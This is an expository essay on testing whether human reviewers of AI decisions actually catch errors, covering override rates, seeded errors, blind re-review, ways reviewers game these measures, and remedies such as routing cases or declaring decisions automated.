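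People affected by a decision usually see only their own case, but they can pool their complaints. A single Uber driver could hardly have shown that account deactivations were automatic across the company. A French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, submitted complaints from 171 drivers to France's data protection authority. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (October 2026) reports that the authority found Uber had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and fined the company €824,990,000. Uber has appealed.

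### Access logs and reading times

Access logs are the weakest of five common measures, because they can show that a reviewer did not open a file but not that the reviewer thought about what was in it. A missing entry is evidence that nobody looked only if the log is complete, which it was not in the Reddy case. An auditor can test a log by opening a few files through every available route and checking that each visit appears. It also helps to know which parts of a file the reviewer opened, because a loan officer who opened the summary page but not the bank statements could not have noticed a mistake in the statements.

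Time per item is somewhat more informative if the auditor compares it with the shortest time the job could take. Adults read ordinary English prose silently at roughly 240 words a minute, so a 1,200-word file takes about five minutes. Someone who signs 200 such files in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each and cannot be reading them in full. For images or forms, the auditor can ask skilled reviewers to work as fast as they can without missing planted mistakes, and use their times as the minimum.

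The share of approvals made in less than the minimum time a review needs is more useful than the average review time, which can hide rushed approvals. A reviewer who spends 118 seconds on half the files and two seconds on the rest averages a minute per file. Cigna's alleged 1.2 seconds per claim is too short to read a patient's file, and the reported 20 seconds per Lavender target is too short to examine the intelligence.

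A review time above the minimum is weak evidence of a careful review. Workers in the emissions experiment spent almost exactly as long on wrong figures as on right ones. An experienced reviewer may know which page matters and skip the others, so a short time should prompt questions, not an automatic finding of fault.

### Why a low override rate proves little

The override rate is the share of the AI's outputs that reviewers change or reject. It is easy to calculate, and critics often cite a low one as proof of rubber-stamping. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS cites this figure as a reason to question how independent the officers' judgment was, but accepts that it may reflect trust in the tool.

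Reviewers should seldom overrule an accurate system. If VioGén's recommendations were wrong 5% of the time, officers who caught every mistake and made none of their own would agree with the system in 95% of cases, while officers who accepted every recommendation without checking would agree in 100%. Nobody can tell whether a 95% agreement rate is too high without knowing how often the system is wrong.

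The ICO took a sensible position in 2019. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), it wanted organisations to flag reviewers for routinely agreeing with an AI only if they also could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs.

An override rate is more useful once someone has independently measured the AI's error rate. Reviewers cannot correct more errors than the number of outputs they override, so the share of errors they catch cannot exceed the override rate divided by the error rate. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers override 0.1%, they catch at most 2% of its errors. An override rate far below the error rate is therefore strong evidence that the sign-off is nominal. A high override rate does not prove the oversight is real, because the overrides may be mistaken.

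### Two teams with the same override rate

Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 wrong. Two teams each review all 10,000 and override 200. Team A is right in 150 of its overrides. Team B picks its overrides at random, so it is right in about 5% of them, or ten. Each team's other overrides are false overrides, meaning the team rejected a correct decision.

| | Nobody reviews | Team A | Team B |
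|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| AI errors caught | 0 | 150 | 10 |
| False overrides | 0 | 50 | 190 |
| Catch rate | 0% | 30% | 2% |
| Errors left at the end | 500 | 400 | 680 |

The last row follows from a simple formula:

Final errors = AI errors − errors caught + false overrides

Team A's review leaves 500 − 150 + 50 = 400 errors, and Team B's leaves 500 − 10 + 190 = 680. Both teams have an override rate of 2%, but Team A reduces errors by a fifth, while Team B leaves the organisation with more errors than if nobody had reviewed anything.

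Review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right, which becomes harder as the AI improves. If the AI makes only 50 mistakes in 10,000 decisions and reviewers override 200, at least 150 of those overrides are wrong. Even if the reviewers catch all 50 mistakes, they leave three times as many errors as the AI made. When a company cites a steady override rate as proof of vigilance, its reviewers may be making a good system worse.

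The formula is accurate only if overriding a wrong decision corrects it, as it does when the only choices are to approve or refuse. When there are many possible answers, a catch counts only if the replacement is correct. If Team A replaced one wrong answer with another in 30 of its 150 catches, 430 errors would remain.

It also treats all errors as equally bad. Team B prevents ten errors and causes 190, so its work is worthwhile only if each error it prevents would have done more than 19 times as much harm as each one it causes. That could be true if the AI was missing tumours and a wrong override meant an extra scan, but it is unlikely for ordinary loan applications.

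### Telling good outputs from bad

Team A is better than Team B at telling right outputs from wrong ones, which is different from being more willing to refuse. Signal detection theory, developed in the 1950s partly to study radar operators, has separate measures for the two. Gaube and colleagues use these terms to describe monitoring an AI, with overseers collecting signs of trouble until they have enough evidence to act.

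The usual measure of the ability to tell good from bad is called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

The false override rate is the share of correct outputs that reviewers reject. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Team A's catch rate is 30%, and its false override rate is 50 out of 9,500, or about 0.5%, so its d′ is roughly −0.52 + 2.56, or 2.0. Team B rejects 2% of the wrong outputs and 2% of the correct ones, so its d′ is zero, which means it cannot tell them apart.

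Suppose a manager tells Team A to refuse more often, without giving it more time, training or evidence. The team's d′ stays at about 2.0, but its reviewers now act on weaker suspicions. Under the theory's standard assumptions, catching half of the AI's errors also means making about 200 false overrides, which leaves 500 − 250 + 200 = 450 errors, more than the 400 left before. The organisation might still prefer this if missed errors are especially harmful. But anyone who looked only at the catch rate, which rose from 30% to 50%, would think the reviewers had improved.

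A test of reviewers therefore has to include right outputs as well as wrong ones. Someone who rejects everything catches every error.

### Seeded errors

An organisation can test its reviewers by placing known wrong outputs, called seeded errors, in their queues and counting how many they stop. The reviewers know that tests take place but not which cases are tests. The organisation withdraws any seeded errors the reviewers miss before those errors take effect.

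A team that catches none of 60 seeded errors may still have a true catch rate above zero, since it could have been unlucky. If the true rate is p, the chance of missing all n seeded errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 5% and 60 errors, that chance is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. A team that catches one error in 20 would thus be quite unlikely to miss all 60, so the true rate is very probably below 5%.

Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if something never happens in n trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/n. Here that is 3/60, or 5%. With 300 trials it would be 1%. The rule also applies to misses, so if the team catches all 60 errors, it very probably misses fewer than 5% of such errors.

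Results in between are less precise. A team that catches 18 of 60 errors has a measured catch rate of 30%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 43%. Even that range shows that the team does some real checking but misses most errors.

Testing an individual takes much longer than testing a team. If 1% of cases are seeded and a reviewer handles 100 cases a day, the reviewer needs 60 working days to see 60 seeded errors. An organisation could get a result for a team of 20 in three days, but each person would have seen only about three seeded errors. Someone who missed all three might still catch 60% of errors in general, so it would be unfair to discipline them for those misses.

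The result also depends on which errors the organisation plants. In the emissions experiment, workers caught 82% of garbled numbers but only 31% of figures that broke the reporting rules. If 80% of a system's real mistakes were rule errors and the rest were garbled numbers, those workers would catch about 41% of them, but a test that used only garbled numbers would give a rate of 82%. Mistakes found through appeals and complaints make more realistic planted errors than ones a manager invents, although they leave out the kinds that nobody has noticed.

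Regulators have so far only hinted at seeding. The ICO's toolkit suggests optional "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information to check whether reviewers' input is meaningful. The EDPS recommends simulated anomalies, mainly to keep reviewers alert, citing airport security as an example.

### Projected weapons at airports

Airports have planted false threats during real baggage screening for more than two decades, using a technique called threat image projection. At unpredictable moments, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button if they see a threat. The software then shows whether the threat was projected and, if so, removes it so that the screener can check the bag's real contents again. If the screener misses a projected threat, a message shows the correct answer. The system records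 each person's hits and misses.

The weapon exists only on the screen, so a miss lets nothing dangerous onto the plane. Screeners also find out immediately how they did, which loan officers and content moderators rarely can. EU rules allow airports to count work with the system towards screeners' regular training if its library holds at least 6,000 images. The minimum is that high partly because screeners would soon recognise a small set.

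Seeding errors to test reviewers may also improve their performance. In a laboratory study published in *Nature* in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. If real errors are rare, adding seeded ones could keep reviewers more alert to them. But a hospital that seeded errors for a month and then stopped could not assume its reviewers would keep catching real errors at the same rate.

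Projected images test only whether screeners recognise a threat on an X-ray. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including searches of passengers' bodies, so they do not show that the projected images had failed. Similarly, a seeded insurance claim can show whether a doctor notices a mistake in the file, but not whether the company acts on the doctor's refusal.

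### Where seeding would be dangerous

A planted error in a bank or hospital can cause harm if it takes effect. A false scan report could end up in a patient's record and lead a doctor to treat the patient for a disease they do not have. The software that withdraws planted errors after reviewers miss them also needs testing. If it failed once in 1,000 times and reviewers missed 70% of the planted errors, about one planted error in 1,400 would take effect. While a bank could correct a wrong letter and apologise, an army could not undo a strike on a school that someone had added to the target list as a test.

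Military reviewers should see seeded targets only in exercises, on a system with no connection to weapons. Officers would know they were in an exercise and might check more carefully than usual, so the result would probably be too favourable. In emergency departments, even a harmless fictional patient takes a doctor's attention away from a real one. In content moderation, some seeds would be illegal, since nobody may create child abuse material to test a moderator. A law firm can plant an invented case in a draft, but if the draft reaches the court, the firm has filed a false citation.

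Seeded cases are safer if they use fictional people rather than false information about real ones. An insurer can invent a patient with a complete file and an obviously wrong refusal, and nobody loses treatment if the reviewer approves the refusal. The organisation also has to keep seeded cases out of its statistics and out of any data it uses to retrain the AI, because the software could otherwise learn from the invented mistakes.

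### Blind re-review of a random sample

The strongest measure uses real cases. An auditor draws a random sample of finished decisions and gives each file to a second qualified reviewer, without the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision. The auditor then compares the three answers to estimate the numbers used in the formula, which are the AI's errors, the errors the first reviewer caught and the false overrides. The EDPS describes a similar way to avoid bias from the first judgment, in which two people assess the same case in parallel without knowing each other's decisions.

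The auditor needs the AI's original output for this test, so the organisation must store it. If only the final decisions survive, agreement between the two reviewers shows that the decisions were accurate but not that the first reviewer contributed anything.

Real errors are rarer than seeded ones, so the auditor needs a larger sample. In the example with two teams, 1,000 random decisions would include about 50 AI errors, of which Team A would have caught about 15. The measured catch rate would be 30%, with a plausible range from 19% to 44%, which is slightly less precise than the result from 60 seeded errors. If the AI were wrong only once in 200 decisions, the auditor would need to review about 10,000 decisions to find 50 errors.

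An auditor can tell the two teams apart with less work by re-reviewing only their overrides. This takes 200 files per team and would show that Team A was right in 150 cases and Team B in ten. The auditor can then sample the approvals to find errors the team missed. Team A's 9,800 approvals include 350 missed errors, so a sample of 560 should contain about 20. The second reviewer should get the overrides and approvals mixed together, because someone who knows that a file was an override may guess what the answer should be.

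Second reviewers make mistakes too. When they disagree with the first reviewer, a third person may have to decide, and in some fields experts never agree on one right answer. Two reviewers can also agree because they relied on the same faulty record, as reportedly happened before the strike on the school in Minab. Some of the sampled files therefore need evidence from outside the organisation, such as a phone call to the applicant or a new satellite image.

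The EDPS points out that sampling finds harm only after it has happened, and that people outside the sample may never learn of a mistake in their case. These are good reasons not to replace individual review with sampling where the law requires individual review, but they do not make sampling a worse test of whether that review works.

### How people game the measures

Once reviewers or managers know what an auditor will measure, they can produce the right number without doing the work.

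| Measure | How to fake it | What makes faking harder |
|---|---|---|
| Access log | Open each file and close it again | Record which pages the reviewer opened |
| Time per item | Leave the file open during a coffee break | Count only active time, and compare it with the hours worked |
| Override rate | Reject cases at random or make trivial changes | Re-review the overrides |
| Catch rate on seeded errors | Plant easy errors, or warn reviewers when a test is coming | Have an outsider choose the errors and the timing |
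| Blind re-review | Pick the files, or pick a friendly second reviewer | Have an outsider draw the sample after the decisions are final |

Tests based on time are especially easy to game. An employer could set the software to block approval until a file has been open for two minutes, and every approval would then pass a two-minute test, even if the reviewer spent the time answering emails. Counting scrolls and clicks would catch some of this, but a careful reader may not touch the mouse for a while, and constant monitoring is unpleasant for reviewers who do their job properly.

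Override quotas can do more damage. If a manager requires everyone to overrule the AI in 2% of cases, a reviewer with no time to look can meet the quota by overriding at random, as Team B does. That adds 180 errors per 10,000 decisions compared with approving everything. In its toolkit, the ICO asks organisations to log the reason for each override. This makes random overrides harder to justify, but a reviewer can use a language model to write a plausible reason in seconds, and someone has to open the file to check whether it is true.

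Reviewers can learn to recognise seeded errors. A fictional applicant may have an unusual account number or a suspiciously tidy file, and colleagues warn one another. An auditor can check for this by using a blind re-review to find real errors, then comparing the share of those that reviewers had caught with the share of seeded errors they caught. If a team catches 90% of the seeded errors but only 30% of similar real ones, it has probably learned to spot the test.

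## How to make review real, and when to drop the signature

If an organisation tests its reviewers and finds that they catch few errors, it can change the job so that they catch more, or it can stop collecting signatures and protect people in some other way. Researchers have tried several changes to the job, and one of the best-tested raises accuracy by making reviewers agree with the AI more often, which helps only when the AI is right.

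### Judging first, or never seeing the answer

Reviewers who record their own answer before they see the AI's can compare the two, but doing so made little difference in two studies. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) tested this in an experiment with 149 American loan specialists. They saw the loan application before the AI's signal in 90% of cases and after it in the rest, and the experiment also varied whether they had to estimate the chance of repayment in between. Neither the order nor the early estimate systematically changed their decisions. Pesapane's radiologists likewise gained almost no protection from deciding first.

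One reason may be that committing to an answer makes confident people less likely to switch to the AI's, and confident people are not always right. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles alone, then saw an AI's answer, then an explanation. Each extra point of initial confidence, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. But before seeing the AI's answer, participants had an average confidence of 3.66 and got only 37% of the puzzles right. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy to 49.8%, while the explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

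The drawback is that the reviewer must judge every case in full without help. A hospital might have another reason to accept the extra work, since mock jurors were more lenient toward a radiologist who had read the scan twice.

An organisation can also keep the AI's answer from reviewers and ask them a narrower question. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which the AI was unsure. Seeing the AI's leading answers helped them on the 46 questions it got right and made no meaningful difference on the 76 it got wrong. People who worked on parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers did not show this pattern. An insurer could similarly ask a doctor whether a file contains a qualifying diagnosis, rather than whether she agrees with a refusal.

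### Reasons for agreeing as well as refusing

Many organisations ask reviewers for reasons only when they reject the AI's output. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that this makes the AI's output the default and makes disagreement feel exceptional and risky. The emissions experiment is consistent with this, since workers who had to correct every figure they rejected flagged fewer. Asking reviewers to explain approvals too would remove the difference in effort.

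The closest test is a 2000 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, which Jovchevski and his co-authors describe. Participants who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of both commission and omission, while those who had to answer only for a separate tracking task did not improve. The evidence is indirect because answering for one's accuracy differs from writing a reason for every case.

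At two minutes each, written reasons for 200 approvals would take almost seven hours. Asking for reasons on a random tenth of decisions, both approvals and refusals, would reduce that to about 40 minutes. The reviewer would learn which decisions needed a reason only after making them. Somebody would still have to compare some of the reasons with the files.

### Fewer cases, and the right ones

Limiting caseloads gives reviewers time to check each case properly. If a proper check takes ten minutes, one person can do at most 48 in an eight-hour day, so an organisation with 480 cases a day needs ten reviewers. The staffing cost is easy to calculate, but the benefit is less certain.

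The best field evidence comes from the small-business lender in Zhejiang. In a December 2025 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues compared explanations for differences in how much loan officers added to profit. Fatigue and complexity together accounted for 38% of the explanatory power, more than personal motives (14%) or knowledge the AI lacked (10%). Fatigue alone had a small effect, and complex applications, such as those from borrowers with several lenders, did two to four times as much damage. The lender would probably gain more from keeping complex applications away from officers than from shortening the officers' queue.

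In that version, the officers' average contribution was also about −0.5% of the amount lent, while in the later one it is +0.2%. The study is therefore better evidence of when officers help than of whether they help on average.

Another remedy is to send people only some of the cases. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) studied this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 1,501 Americans to judge 30 statements each as true or false, with an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better by following it. When it was 50%, the AI could only guess, while people were right 62% of the time. Unlike the AI, they could search the web. The researchers used these results to predict how accurate different arrangements would be.

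| Who decides | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 67.3% |
| People who see one of three signal levels | 73.2% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| People who see the AI's full estimate | 73.5% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.8% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 75.1% |

A second experiment tested every arrangement except AI alone, and the results came within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. Dividing the cases produced nearly all of the gain, and showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain ones added almost nothing.

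The original AI was GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best arrangement still sent people a substantial share of cases, though far fewer than with GPT-4o, and was barely more accurate than the AI alone.

Reviewers may also prefer to check fewer decisions. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. The experts often tried to check everything, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about making sure borderline answers got a fair mark.

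An AI's confidence is a poor guide to which cases need human review if its information is wrong. Software that relied on a database listing the Minab school as a military site could have been very confident. It is safer for a person to review any case where evidence exists outside the system, such as an applicant's own account, along with a random sample of the confident cases. The developer should not set the threshold for review alone. Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, models a provider that shares the losses from errors with the reviewer, and finds that the provider designs its advice around whether it will trigger a review.

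### Showing less: the loan specialists

An organisation can also show reviewers less of what the AI has calculated. Suppose a credit model puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 57%, and the lender tells the loan officer only that it is above 50%. This can help because many officers give an AI's score too little weight. One who dislikes an application may refuse it despite a score of 57%. "Above 50%" could mean anything up to 100%, so it is as persuasive as a typical high score and may change her mind. She would approve an applicant at 95% either way. A perfectly rational officer would not gain from seeing less, because the exact figure contains more information.

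The cut-off matters. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that a good choice is usually the point at which the lender, knowing only the AI's score, would expect to break even:

Cut-off = cost of a bad loan ÷ (cost of a bad loan + gain from a good loan)

If a bad loan costs as much as a good one earns, the cut-off is 50%. If it costs four times as much, the cut-off is 80%.

The researchers tested this in October and November 2024. Their specialists had an average of 12 years' experience, and each decided on 60 real applications to the lender Home Credit. Ten were for practice, and ten fell under each of five conditions. Specialists earned 10 cents for each correct decision, which meant approving someone who had repaid on time or refusing someone who had not. They saw facts such as income, loan size and three credit scores. The AI also had all of this information.

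| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 67.8% |
| Application and the AI's score from 0 to 100 | 69.8% |
| Application and whether the score was above 30 | 68.8% |
| Application and whether the score was above 50 | 73.8% |
| Application and whether the score was above 70 | 66.6% |

The message with a cut-off of 50 beat every other condition. The exact score was not significantly better than no AI. Specialists took 42.6 seconds per application with the best message, about three seconds less than with the score. The message helped mainly by leading specialists to approve good borrowers they would otherwise have refused. The gain over the application alone was 9.5 points for men and 2.6 for women, although both had started at about the same level. When offered a choice afterwards, 69 specialists preferred the exact score, 45 a yes-or-no message and 35 no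 AI.

Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and always following the AI 82%. The specialists knew nothing useful that the AI did not, so the best message was the one that persuaded them to overrule it less. The experiment shows how to limit the damage when the law requires a person whom the organisation does not need, but not how to make that person a better check. Showing a loan officer "above 50%" instead of 51% hides the fact that the case is close.

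The experiment also leaves out applicants whom Home Credit rejected, because they have no repayment records. The fact-checkers, who could look for information themselves, did no better with a simplified signal than with the full estimate. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered a follow-up that adapts the signal to each underwriter's past decisions. Their model predicts a further gain of 2.5 points.

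More detail can help when reviewers are able to check it. Cohen and colleagues gave people logic questions from an American law school entrance test, along with help from an AI that answered 60% of them correctly. People who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw its written reasoning scored 72.5%, which was better than the AI. But the people who saw the reasoning still corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors.

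### Slowing the reviewer down

Some designers want to make approval harder. Jovchevski and his co-authors distinguish reviewers who never look at evidence against the AI from those who look and defer to it anyway. They cite a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist prompted pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Three-quarters did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. Only a quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

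They propose two kinds of friction. A "reflection machine" asks the reviewer questions, such as what else could explain a finding or what is unusual about this patient. A "defeater" presents a reason to doubt the output. It may warn that the data are unreliable or, more usefully in their view, show evidence for a different conclusion, such as blood results that fit another disease.

The proposal is a philosophical argument and includes no direct trial of either tool. The nearest support comes from Buçinca's experiment with meal ingredients and from the loan evaluators described by Arizona State University, who did best when they noticed inconsistencies in the algorithm's reasons. Both tools take time, so they are useless for decisions that must be made in seconds. With too many warnings, reviewers would be overloaded or learn to click past them. Counter-evidence would not help if it came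 from the same database that misled the AI.

Friction that works in the first week may stop working once reviewers are used to it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They divide the effect of assistance at any moment into two parts:

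Overall effect = effect on first use + habituation effect

Suppose a new prompt raises the catch rate by 20 points when reviewers first use it, but by only 4 points among those who have used it for six months. The habituation effect is −16 points, and a one-day trial would miss it. To measure it, Wang and Baiocchi would randomly assign some people to have the assistance throughout, some never to have it, and others to start or stop at different times. Results from the people who stop would show whether relying on the tool has weakened their own skills.

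Jovchevski and his co-authors accept that reflection can become another formality. They hope that unpredictable follow-up questions will prevent this, but worry that users may settle into a comfortable routine with a language model. Until somebody runs a long trial, an organisation that adds friction should repeat its test with seeded errors months later.

### Declaring the decision automated

An organisation can instead admit that no person decides individual cases. It would declare the decision automated, prove the system's accuracy, check a random sample of outcomes, offer an appeal to someone who can change the result, and compensate people harmed by the system's errors without requiring them to prove carelessness.

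The strongest argument for dropping the signature is that it frees people to work where they can change something. Suppose a company makes 300,000 decisions a year and an employee spends a minute signing each one, or 5,000 hours in total. In the same time, staff could spend half an hour on each of 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and 7,000 appeals. Appellants can supply facts the system never had, and the evidence for human judgment is best in such cases. People would also know that nobody had checked their case, and the company could not blame a clerk. As AI improves, removing the signer sacrifices less accuracy, and it may already make decisions more accurate.

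Schwemer and Koivisto, writing in Verfassungsblog, criticise the assumption in EU law that a human is the safer choice. This assumption can entrench bad practices simply because people carry them out, and exclude well-designed automation that would do better.

The company should not be the only judge of its own accuracy. Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it, which would rightly put the burden of proof on them. Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, has proposed "institutionalised distrust", in which overseers serve limited terms, decide collectively and justify their decisions, so that protection does not depend on one person's vigilance. For declared automation, this could mean an outside panel that draws the sample, publishes the error rate and can suspend the system.

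Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find a related weakness in the EU's rules. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, where design and working conditions help cause it. They want technical standards to refer to current research and to hold both provider and deployer accountable. This would help where the law still requires human oversight.

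### What a human may still be needed for

Few people appeal. If 5% of 300,000 refusals are wrong, 15,000 people have been wrongly refused. At the 0.2% appeal rate that Cigna's opponents estimate, only 600 people would appeal, so at least 14,400 wrong refusals would stand. When the random sample reveals an error, the company should therefore have to find and correct similar cases without waiting for complaints. Schwemer and Koivisto also doubt that a later review can undo the harm an automated removal has already done.

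Accuracy may not be all that matters. In the debate over autonomous weapons, some philosophers argue that killing a person without any human judgment disregards that person's dignity, because a machine cannot grasp the worth of a life. The same could apply to imprisoning someone or taking away their child. A defendant might still prefer a more accurate machine to a fallible judge, but we can't work out what people owe each other from an error rate. Jovchevski and his co-authors support the dignity argument, yet they think a wrong decision by a person who defers to a machine despite contrary evidence can be morally worse than the same decision by an openly autonomous system. Their argument supports human sign-off only when the person signing judges the case.

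A person may also be the last chance to stop a catastrophe. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. He used knowledge that the system did not use and was willing to contradict its warning.

The value of a chance to catch an error depends on the harm the error would do. Suppose an AI makes ten errors in 10,000 decisions, and reviewers who spend 15 minutes on each decision catch three of them. The review takes 2,500 hours, or more than 800 hours for each error caught. Spending that long would be reasonable to stop a wrongful execution but absurd to correct a £50 refund. If reviewers catch no errors, removing them loses nothing, but fixing the review may be better than dropping it.

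### Matching the remedy to the decision

Declared automation suits decisions that are numerous and easy to reverse, such as small refunds, routine loan refusals and most spam removals. Where the law requires a human reviewer, the organisation should send reviewers the cases where they can learn something new. A simplified signal makes sense only if tests have shown that the AI is more accurate than its reviewers and that the reviewers have no useful information of their own.

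Rare, irreversible decisions justify combining the most demanding remedies: the reviewer makes a first judgment without the AI, consults evidence from outside its database, gives reasons for approving as well as refusing, and has enough time to say no. No long trial has shown that any of these works, but a few extra hours are a small burden compared with a wrongful death.

Neither approach suits decisions that are both numerous and irreversible, such as wartime strikes on people from a long list. Sampling finds errors too late, and a reviewer with a long queue cannot check each case properly. The number of decisions has to fall to what people can review. If a real check takes 20 minutes, three officers working ten hours can approve at most 90 targets a day, however many the software proposes.

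Organisations can also make some decisions more reversible. A claimant whose disability benefit is stopped may lose their home before an appeal succeeds, even if the agency can later restore the payments. If the agency keeps paying until the appeal is over, it can correct a mistake before the claimant is harmed.
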